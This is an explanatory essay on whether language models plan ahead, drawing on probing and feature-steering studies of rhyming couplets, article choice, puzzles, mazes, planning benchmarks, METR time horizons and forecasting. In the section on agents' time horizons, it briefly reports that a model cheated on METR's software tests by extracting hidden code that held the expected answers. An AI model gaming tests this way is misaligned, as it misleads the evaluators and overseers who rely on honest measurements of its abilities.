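The other predictions also suggested a short horizon. In the smaller model, the probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. The probes could predict tokens further ahead only on tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed template, and they did much worse on Qwen3-32B. They could predict the length of the reasoning on Parity, but that can be inferred from the length of the list. In a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, the reasoning is as long as the path between them, and the probes predicted its length poorly.

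Reinforcement learning evidently didn't teach the smaller model to look further ahead on these tasks, though it could have. Writing out the steps may even reduce the need to look ahead, since the model can work out each step when it reaches it.

### Rhyme as an exception

A rhyming couplet constrains the sound of one later word at a predictable position. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in something like "night", while the words in between are largely free. Ma and Rui had models complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. The rhyming word came about eight tokens later on average, yet these probes did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text.

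Ma and Rui also probed the hidden state at the first token of the second line. If a model simply carried information about the rhyme from token to token, the results there should be similar to those at the line break. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the probe was more accurate at the line break, and the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap, but the largest ones did. Ma and Rui measured each model's gap at the layer where it was largest, which slightly favours larger models because they have more layers. That bias is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Gemma's.

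A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there. But a probe that predicts "night" may only be reading a copy of the sound of "fright", which is enough to guess "night". As with Elman's "guuu", a correct prediction could come from either memory or anticipation.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can also detect information that doesn't influence what the model writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model isn't planning.

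In a more realistic test, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model was about to write. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

Next, they replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from another story that had led to a different animal. If the hidden states there determined the animal, the model should have written the other story's animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually stayed the same.

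The experiment shows that a probe can predict a later word from hidden states that have little effect on it. It doesn't show that the choice was still open when the sentence began, because the original opening sentence was still in the prompt and a model could have worked out the same animal from it again. The sentences also showed no sign of preparation. In one, the words before "fox" were "small, curious", which would suit many animals.

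### The "rabbit" couplet

The best-known evidence that a model does use such information comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

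To find out how, the researchers had to make the network's internal activity readable. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a sound. This let the researchers trace which features raised the activity of others. They then tested what they found by altering the same features in the original model.

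The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end. The end of the first line had activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated the features for these candidate words. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features that are normally active before comparisons.

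Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains the comparison to a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at various tokens, but this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

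They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". These endings don't rhyme with "light", but the lines lead up to them naturally. One line the researchers list as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected feature carried the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word.

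The 70% figure measures how reliably the model follows an artificial plan, not how often it forms one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tool missed it. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are a biased selection. Maar and colleagues add that outsiders can't repeat the work because the model is proprietary. Lindsey and colleagues show that this kind of anticipation occurs in one model, but not that it is common.

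### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen used the couplet result to define planning, which requires a model to meet two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a word or concept at least one token beyond the next causes the model to write it. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

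Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

They tested this on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was the choice between "a" and "an" after openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun still to come. Of the 458 examples, 353 required "a", so a program that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The revealing measure is therefore how often a model found "an" when "an" was correct:

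| Model size | When "a" was correct | When "an" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | More than 80% | Never; always wrote "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | More than 80% | Sometimes, improving with size |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | More than 80% |

When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest models usually produced the intended noun, so the smaller models' failures didn't come from a lack of knowledge. In a similar task about counting animals, small models produced the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could predict the later word once they reached its position, but didn't use that word to choose the one before it.

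Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the expected noun, such as "accountant", were already active before the model wrote "a" or "an". When they set these features to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly with "an", the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples where a model had wrongly failed to choose "an", its probability rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference where the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

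The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features that promote "an", rather than directly by resembling the output for "an". When the researchers boosted the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, most of the effect vanished. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case the article would be the beginning of the word and not a preparation for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, and that "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a single unit.

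This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning, though only from one word to the next. The representation is a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' terms, so it doesn't require pre-caching. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem necessary either, since the Qwen-3 models that had only been pretrained predicted "an" slightly more often than the finished versions. However, Hanna and Ameisen did not repeat the interventions on the pretrained models.

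### Couplets in open models

The same Qwen-3 models did much less planning when completing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting near-rhymes such as "craze" and "page".

Judging by their features, the larger Qwen-3 models, unlike Claude, usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features associated with an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to look back at the end of the first line and retrieve the sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, the rhyme came more than two words sooner. Sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

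To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and adding those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the condition for forward planning. The words leading up to it also changed. To check whether the new words suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered line and the original one, and had the model finish each while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line, so the changed words were no better a preparation for it than the original ones.

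In a few couplets, a feature for one specific word, such as "night", was active slightly before the word appeared. When the researchers boosted such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes built a phrase around the word, like "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence adapted to fit it.

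Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they averaged the hidden states at the end of many first lines. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state of a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one Gemma model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

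To test whether the earlier words in the second line led toward the rhyme, Maar and colleagues hid the first line, removed the last word of the second and had the model fill it in again. For example, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model would have to supply "trick". It now had no line to rhyme with, but every model still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In all 23 models, steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in answers to questions.

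### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui looked at the position of the plan. They took hidden states from a couplet whose first line ended in one word, such as "fear", and put them into the same couplet with a different ending, such as "fright". They did this either at the last word of the line or at the line break, and counted how often the model then rhymed with the substituted word. When they replaced the states in all layers at once, the results were:

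| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of anticipation, because replacing every hidden state at "fright" with those for "fear" is nearly the same as giving the model a different first line. Replacing the hidden states at the line break is more informative, and only Gemma-3-27B responded to that. Its rhyme depended on the hidden state at the last word up to about layer 30, and on the one at the line break in later layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

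Probes could read information about the rhyme at the line break in the other large models too, but those models did not use it. They drew the sound from the last word when it was required. This is the clearest demonstration so far that information a probe can read may not affect what a model writes. The results come from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 attempts at each, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large to be chance. Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma-2 9B, but not in most other models.

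### Why the studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any backward planning in couplets, while Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested. Both studies include Qwen-3, so a difference between models can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The studies set different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues look for any preparation that raises the chance of the rhyme above its usual rate, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether altering the plan produces a line that suits the new rhyme better than the old line did.

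Their tests may also err in opposite directions. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished each line, which may have hidden a small benefit from the words before the rhyme. They also acknowledge that their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. Maar and colleagues' averages capture everything that the lines in a group have in common, including meaning. Lines that end in "-ight" often mention light or night, so steering towards the sound may also steer towards that subject. A line about brightness could then end in "light" even if the model hadn't prepared for a rhyme. Some of the backward planning they report may therefore come from a change of topic.

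The two studies agree more about what happens inside the models than their conclusions suggest. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In the four couplets they analysed, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Hanna and Ameisen describe much the same late retrieval of the rhyme sound in Qwen-3. A model that works this way can still prepare the last few words of a line, but it doesn't have to choose a rhyme before starting the line.

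Models differ more in where they store a plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B store it at the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B does not, though it is much larger than Gemma. Size alone can't explain this difference, and Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where it lowers their loss enough, and only after they have used up easier ways to lower it. Articles occur in almost every paragraph, so planning for them can lower loss more often than planning for couplets, which are rare. They also cite Bachmann and Nagarajan on teacher forcing. A model that fails to predict "an" in training is given it anyway, and can then predict "accountant" without having planned it. In the reasoning problems that Xu and colleagues studied, the answer is often too hard to compute in advance, so models can plan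 only a short way ahead there and still plan further in verse.

### Whether a planned rhyme is only a recognised pattern

A sceptic can accept all these results and still maintain that the models only recognise patterns. Training text contains many couplets. On this view, a model has learned to respond to a line ending in "grab it", followed by a line break, with "rabbit", much as an image classifier learns to respond to ears and whiskers with "cat". Hanna and Ameisen provide some support for this view. The features for planned words appear to be the same ones that respond to those words in ordinary text, and nothing in them marks the word as not yet written.

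The sceptic is probably right that the model arrives at "rabbit" by association. The features for the sound activate the features for words with that sound. None of the studies shows a model drafting several possible lines internally and choosing the best. Claude did have both "rabbit" and "habit" active, but we don't know whether it compared the lines they would lead to.

But the objection explains only how the representation of "rabbit" arises, and anticipation depends on how that representation affects the words the model writes next. The model writes "like" in the middle of the line partly because "rabbit" is due at the end, and when the researchers suppress "rabbit", the comparison disappears too. This rules out static pattern recognition, because making earlier words fit a later one is what it means to anticipate that word. "Rabbit" was itself computed from the first line, so the output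 still depends only on earlier text. But no predictor, including a human poet, can draw on words that don't exist yet, so this dependence can't be what separates recognition from anticipation.

The reply works only where there is evidence of backward planning. If a model merely retrieves the sound of "fright" when it reaches the end of the next line, it is using information from the first line, and the sceptic's description fits. That covers much of what the Qwen-3 models do in couplets. The evidence for the reply is strongest in the "rabbit" line and "an accountant" examples, where changing the representation of the later word also changed the words before it to fit.

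The sceptic also has a point that this anticipation may not be a general ability. Hanna and Ameisen found that the mechanism for articles differs from the one for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-2 contribute little when the model answers questions. The models seem to have learned to anticipate separately for each kind of pattern, most reliably for common ones.

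## Tasks that cannot be done well without looking ahead

A model's answers alone can be evidence of anticipation if the model must consider later tokens to get the first one right. Most writing doesn't require this. A model can open a letter clumsily and still finish it sensibly, so a good letter doesn't show that the model looked ahead. A better test has a strict requirement at the end and several openings that look equally good.

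### Composing functions and unscrambling sentences

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, one informal tester tried some puzzles of this kind on it. In one, the model received three functions and a starting number:

f(y) = y × y, g(y) = y + 2, h(y) = y × 3, x = 4

The prompt gave f(h(g(x))) = 324 as an example and asked for a composition that equals 50. The outermost function comes first on the page but acts last in the calculation, so the model had to commit to the final step before writing the others. If each function appears once, there are six possible answers:

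| Answer | Calculation |
|---|---|
| f(g(h(x))) | 4 → 12 → 14 → 196 |
| f(h(g(x))) | 4 → 6 → 18 → 324 |
| g(f(h(x))) | 4 → 12 → 144 → 146 |
| g(h(f(x))) | 4 → 16 → 48 → 50 |
| h(f(g(x))) | 4 → 6 → 36 → 108 |
| h(g(f(x))) | 4 → 16 → 18 → 54 |

GPT-4 answered f(g(h(x))). It correctly evaluated that expression as 196 when asked, so it could do the arithmetic. But once it had written "f", neither of the remaining orders could give 50. When the tester told it to try several compositions before answering, it could find the correct ones.

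This puzzle has a shortcut that could let a model get the "g" right without working out the rest. Since 50 is not a square, f can't be the last step, and since it is not a multiple of 3, h can't be either. A target such as 324, which is both a square and a multiple of 3, would be a stricter test. But the shortcut also makes GPT-4's failure look worse, because checking the last step alone would have ruled out "f".

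The tester also asked GPT-4 to unscramble "broke he saw the". The answer is "he broke the saw", but GPT-4 reliably got it wrong because it tended to use "saw" as a verb. Starting with "he saw" leaves "the" and "broke", which complete the sentence only if "the broke" means people without money. "Saw" is probably far more common as a verb than as a noun, so a model that doesn't check which words will be left over is likely to start with "he saw".

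GPT-4's failures on the two puzzles don't support the general conclusion that it cannot anticipate, though the tester found no clear example of anticipation and suspected as much. Models seem to learn to anticipate separately for each kind of pattern, so Claude 3.5 Haiku, which prepares some of its rhymes, might still fail both puzzles. The function puzzle does show that GPT-4 had the knowledge it needed but used it only when it could write out the options first.

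### Mazes with reasoning switched off and on

Mazes pose the same problem for newer models on a larger scale, since a path that starts in the wrong direction may never reach the goal. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves, with no partial credit. OpenAI lets users choose how much its models reason before they answer, so he could run the same model with and without written reasoning. The table shows how many of 100 mazes each model solved:

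| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |

Eight of the mazes were almost empty, with a straight path to the goal. GPT-5.5 solved all eight without reasoning, so it could read the pictures, but it solved only 7 of the other 92. At the low setting, it wrote about 1,000 tokens per maze instead of 100, and nearly all the failures disappeared. Three years after GPT-4, a much stronger model still had a similar weakness when it had to answer immediately. This may be partly because it had too little computation for a long path, whether or not it could look ahead.

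### Planning benchmarks

Researchers in automated planning have tested language models more systematically. A planning problem specifies a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions. The solution is a sequence of those actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal, and a program can check any proposed plan.

The most common example is Blocksworld, in which a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Suppose block C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C immediately achieves half the goal, but it leaves A at the bottom, so the hand has to take the whole stack apart again. The right first move is to lift C off A, even though that achieves neither half of the goal.

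*PlanBench* (2022) turned such problems into a standard test for language models, and even GPT-4 did poorly on most of its Blocksworld tests. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), which proposes training models to recover from failed attempts, attributes failures of this kind to the need to keep track of the blocks over many dependent steps and to recover when an action prevents a necessary later one.

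*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems. But the problems had at most five blocks, and Blocksworld is old and widely discussed, so a model might have been recalling similar solutions. To check this, researchers rename the actions and objects but keep the rules the same, which makes no difference to a program that works from the rules alone. The new names are unrelated words in Mystery Blocksworld and meaningless strings in a randomised version. Ordinary language models solved a few percent of the Mystery problems at best and none of the randomised ones.

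OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of the randomised ones. It took about 111 seconds on average for a randomised problem, whereas Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every one in about a quarter of a second. The accuracy of o1-preview also fell quickly on larger ordinary Blocksworld problems.

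Newer models have done better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with conventional planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and the comparison has since been updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave each model one attempt per problem, without tools, and each planner 30 minutes per problem. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string.

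| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models still solve fewer problems when the wording is disguised, so they do rely on the meanings of words. The drop is now small for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it wrote far more reasoning to compensate. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised the original puzzle, for instance identifying one about pushing boxes around a grid as Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues found that it did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. Its total fell by seven problems in each set of four, so recognition can't be the main reason for its success.

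These scores make it hard to argue that language models can't plan. They are weaker evidence that the models look ahead, because some of the domains require little of it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works, and taking the stacks apart requires no foresight. Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu also depends on two domains with repetitive actions, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. In the other six domains, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Sokoban is the most informative domain because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

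Other work from 2026 is also mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's plans were close to the shortest possible. In its written reasoning, the model listed which blocks it had to remove to reach each block it needed, an approach that takes fewer moves than clearing everything onto the table. But Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 4.2% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topology, or how the parts of a space connect. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 81.87% on the easy planning tasks, compared with 99.87% for people. Evidently, a model can rival specialised planners on problems written in a formal language and still plan badly when the problem takes another form.

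### False first steps

A bad beginning doesn't always mean that a model failed to look ahead. It may have had a plan, but the wrong one. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, use this idea to explain why models seem short-sighted although, as Blondel and colleagues showed, the ideal next-token predictor takes whole continuations into account. They describe the model's plan with Bayes' rule:

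P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The second-to-last factor measures how well a response fits this prompt, and the last is the model's general expectation about responses of this kind. Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so its estimate of what fits is uncertain and its general expectation mostly determines the plan at first. As the model writes, more of the context is its own text, which it interprets with more certainty, and the plan shifts towards responses that fit the prompt.

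They tested this with two models, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). In one experiment, each model was given 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average and asked to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers drifted towards 10. When Llama continued a series it had generated itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. Qwen's first numbers were also too low in some conditions, but whether the earlier numbers were random draws or its own made no statistically significant difference.

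In the other experiment, the models guessed the heights of 60 random people in a row. Yan and colleagues predicted later guesses from the hidden states and found that accuracy fell steeply for guesses further ahead. But predictions of the third guess ahead became much more accurate later in the series, with an R² of nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. They interpret this as a plan becoming stable. However, the models always picked their most probable token, which can make a long list repetitive, and later numbers in a repetitive list are easy to predict without any plan. The researchers also fitted formulas with thousands of inputs to only 69 series, and they do not mention testing the formulas on series left out of the fit.

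Neither experiment requires the kind of looking ahead that the function puzzle does, because no guess has to fit a later one. The theory reasonably explains why a model's first tokens might be worse than the rest, and Llama's results partly support it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for free text. It also helps little with the function puzzle, because the model has already written the first letter by the time its plan improves.

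### Looking ahead in the text

Written reasoning removes the difficulty these tasks create. In the function puzzle, a reasoning model can write out that f(g(h(4))) is 196, which is not the required number, and then that g(h(f(4))) is 50, which is, before it begins its answer. When it has to choose between "f", "g" and "h", the complete solution is already in its context, so it can copy the first letter.

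This is arguably anticipation in the full sense. The draft represents later parts of the answer and affects how the answer begins. A researcher could easily test that effect by changing the draft so that another composition seems to give 50 and seeing whether the answer changes too. A person who solves the puzzle with pencil and paper has also looked ahead. A model that writes down where each move would lead and then picks one is using predictions to choose actions, at least in a puzzle whose rules it knows.

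The opposing view is that this is search added to a short-sighted predictor. To write the draft, the model needs only to pick an untried order, apply the functions one after another and compare the result with 50. Every token follows from the text already written, much as the star-shaped graphs became easy once the models wrote the path backwards. A few lines of ordinary code could run the same search, and it becomes impractical as the number of functions grows, since three functions have six possible orders but ten have more than 3.6 million.

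Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the models get high scores on the mazes by brute force and don't plan a route as people do. They typically converted the picture into a grid of characters and then explored it path by path, even when he told them not to. On 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at medium effort ran into its token limit and solved only 4 of 10.

Some of this search is more selective than brute force. For each maze it solved, GPT-5.5 at the low setting used about a fourteenth as many tokens as Gemini 3 Flash. Terser writing may explain some of that gap, but a model that tried every path would be unlikely to use so few tokens. When Gemini 3.0 Pro lists blocks to remove, it also narrows the search by working back from the goal to what has to happen first. To search this well, a model has to judge which options to pursue, and the network makes that judgement. We can't tell from the text whether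 the network looks ahead to do this or just recognises a promising position, as an experienced chess player might. Xu and colleagues' probes provide little evidence that it looks far ahead, since on most tasks they could decode only the next few tokens of the reasoning.

Therefore, a reasoning model taken together with the text it writes does anticipate the future. But its success on a puzzle is not evidence that the network could anticipate without that text, and GPT-5.5's scores without reasoning suggest that the network mostly can't do this for mazes.

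### How long a task agents can complete

Models now also work as agents, which means that they use tools such as a command line, read the results and decide what to do next. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures how long a job they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model should complete half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

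p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success declines with length. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons for software tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
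| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted its cheating. The cheating included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). Horizons are also shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly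 five hours*.

Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March 2026 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can handle.

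Even a precisely measured horizon of 12 hours would not mean that a model looks 12 hours ahead, because an agent can complete a long task in short steps, correcting its mistakes as it goes. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself describes its tasks as "unpunishing". When a false start does little harm, an agent can succeed by noticing the problem afterwards instead of foreseeing it. In the function puzzle, by contrast, the model can't take back its first letter.

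Next-token training is also only part of the explanation for these results. An agent can write a plan and reread it hundreds of steps later, so the network doesn't have to keep the plan in its hidden states. Tools reduce the need for prediction, since an agent can run its code to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning also rewards preparation more directly than next-token training does.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because computers can easily check the answers. Progress did not visibly speed up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows no external tools, though Epoch AI had little earlier data for comparison. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 also coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but models improved in other ways during the 21 months between the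 two. To isolate what next-token training contributes, METR would have to give its tasks and tools to a model that has only been pretrained and compare its results with those of the finished version.

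## Predicting events in the world

In a puzzle such as Sokoban, the rules determine where each move leads, so a model can look ahead by applying them. Elections and interest rates follow no such rules, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that training on text can't teach a model to predict them.

### Sutton's argument and the replies to it

Sutton argued in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton* that a language model learns only to predict what a person would say. He said a model of the world would let a system predict what will happen, but language models instead mimic people, who have such models.

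Patel replied that a system could hardly imitate trillions of tokens without building a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likewise argued that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. Suppose a match report describes three goals for the home side and one for the visitors, then ends with "the final score was". To predict the next tokens, a model has to count the goals as well as know how reporters write. In a real example, OthelloGPT learned the positions of the pieces from lists of moves. But the score and the positions are facts about what has already happened, and a model that can work them out can't necessarily predict who will win the next match.

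Sutton next argued that a token is something the model does. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction is literally a prediction about what comes next, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. Patel is right about pretraining, where the model predicts tokens that somebody else wrote, including the replies in dialogues, and training corrects its predictions against the actual tokens. Sutton is right about conversation, where the model's own tokens become part of the text and are therefore actions in his sense.

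Patel also pointed out that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said the answer would not be a real prediction, because the model would not be surprised if something else happened and would not change as a result. Patel thought that models do change within a conversation. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another.

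Finally, Sutton said that language models have no goal, and he considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is their goal, but Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has no ground truth to test its knowledge against. Patel brought up the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he compared mathematics to planning with known rules. In the physical world, he said, a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

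Patel later agreed, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that training on text teaches a model what a human was likely to say. He described this imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, and thought it mattered mainly as a starting point for learning from real outcomes. Sutskever had compared training text to fossil fuels, and Patel added that nobody could have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them. He considered it a semantic question whether to call the result of this training a world model or a model of humans.

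The two men's disagreement on that last point, and on whether next-token prediction counts as a goal, is mostly about words, and no experiment could settle it. But we can test some of Sutton's other claims. If he is right, language models should forecast events badly, or at best repeat what people already expect. They should also keep making the same predictions after something unexpected happens.

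### Predictions after the training data ends

A model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. If its training text ends in December, it has no particular basis for predicting the name of a minister who takes office in January. It will give that name too low a probability in each new article, unless something earlier in the text reveals it. A model's predictions of new text should therefore get worse as the world changes.

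Language models similarly get worse at answering forecasting questions as their training data ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which models' performance fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

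This could mean that reading about recent events is a poor substitute for having learned about them in training, as Sutton would expect. But Daily Oracle tests models on past events, and a model may remember the answers to questions from before its training data ended. Part of the decline could then occur because the model can't recall the answers to later questions, rather than because it forecasts less well.

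### How to score a forecast

Many forecasting systems now put a language model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through research and gives it tools. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried one built by the company FutureSearch. He asked it for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents to investigate parts of the question and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and few people would use a preventive spray regularly for a mild illness.

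The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If colds don't halve by 2040, the 7% forecast will score 0.07², or about 0.005. If they do, it will score 0.93², or about 0.865. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

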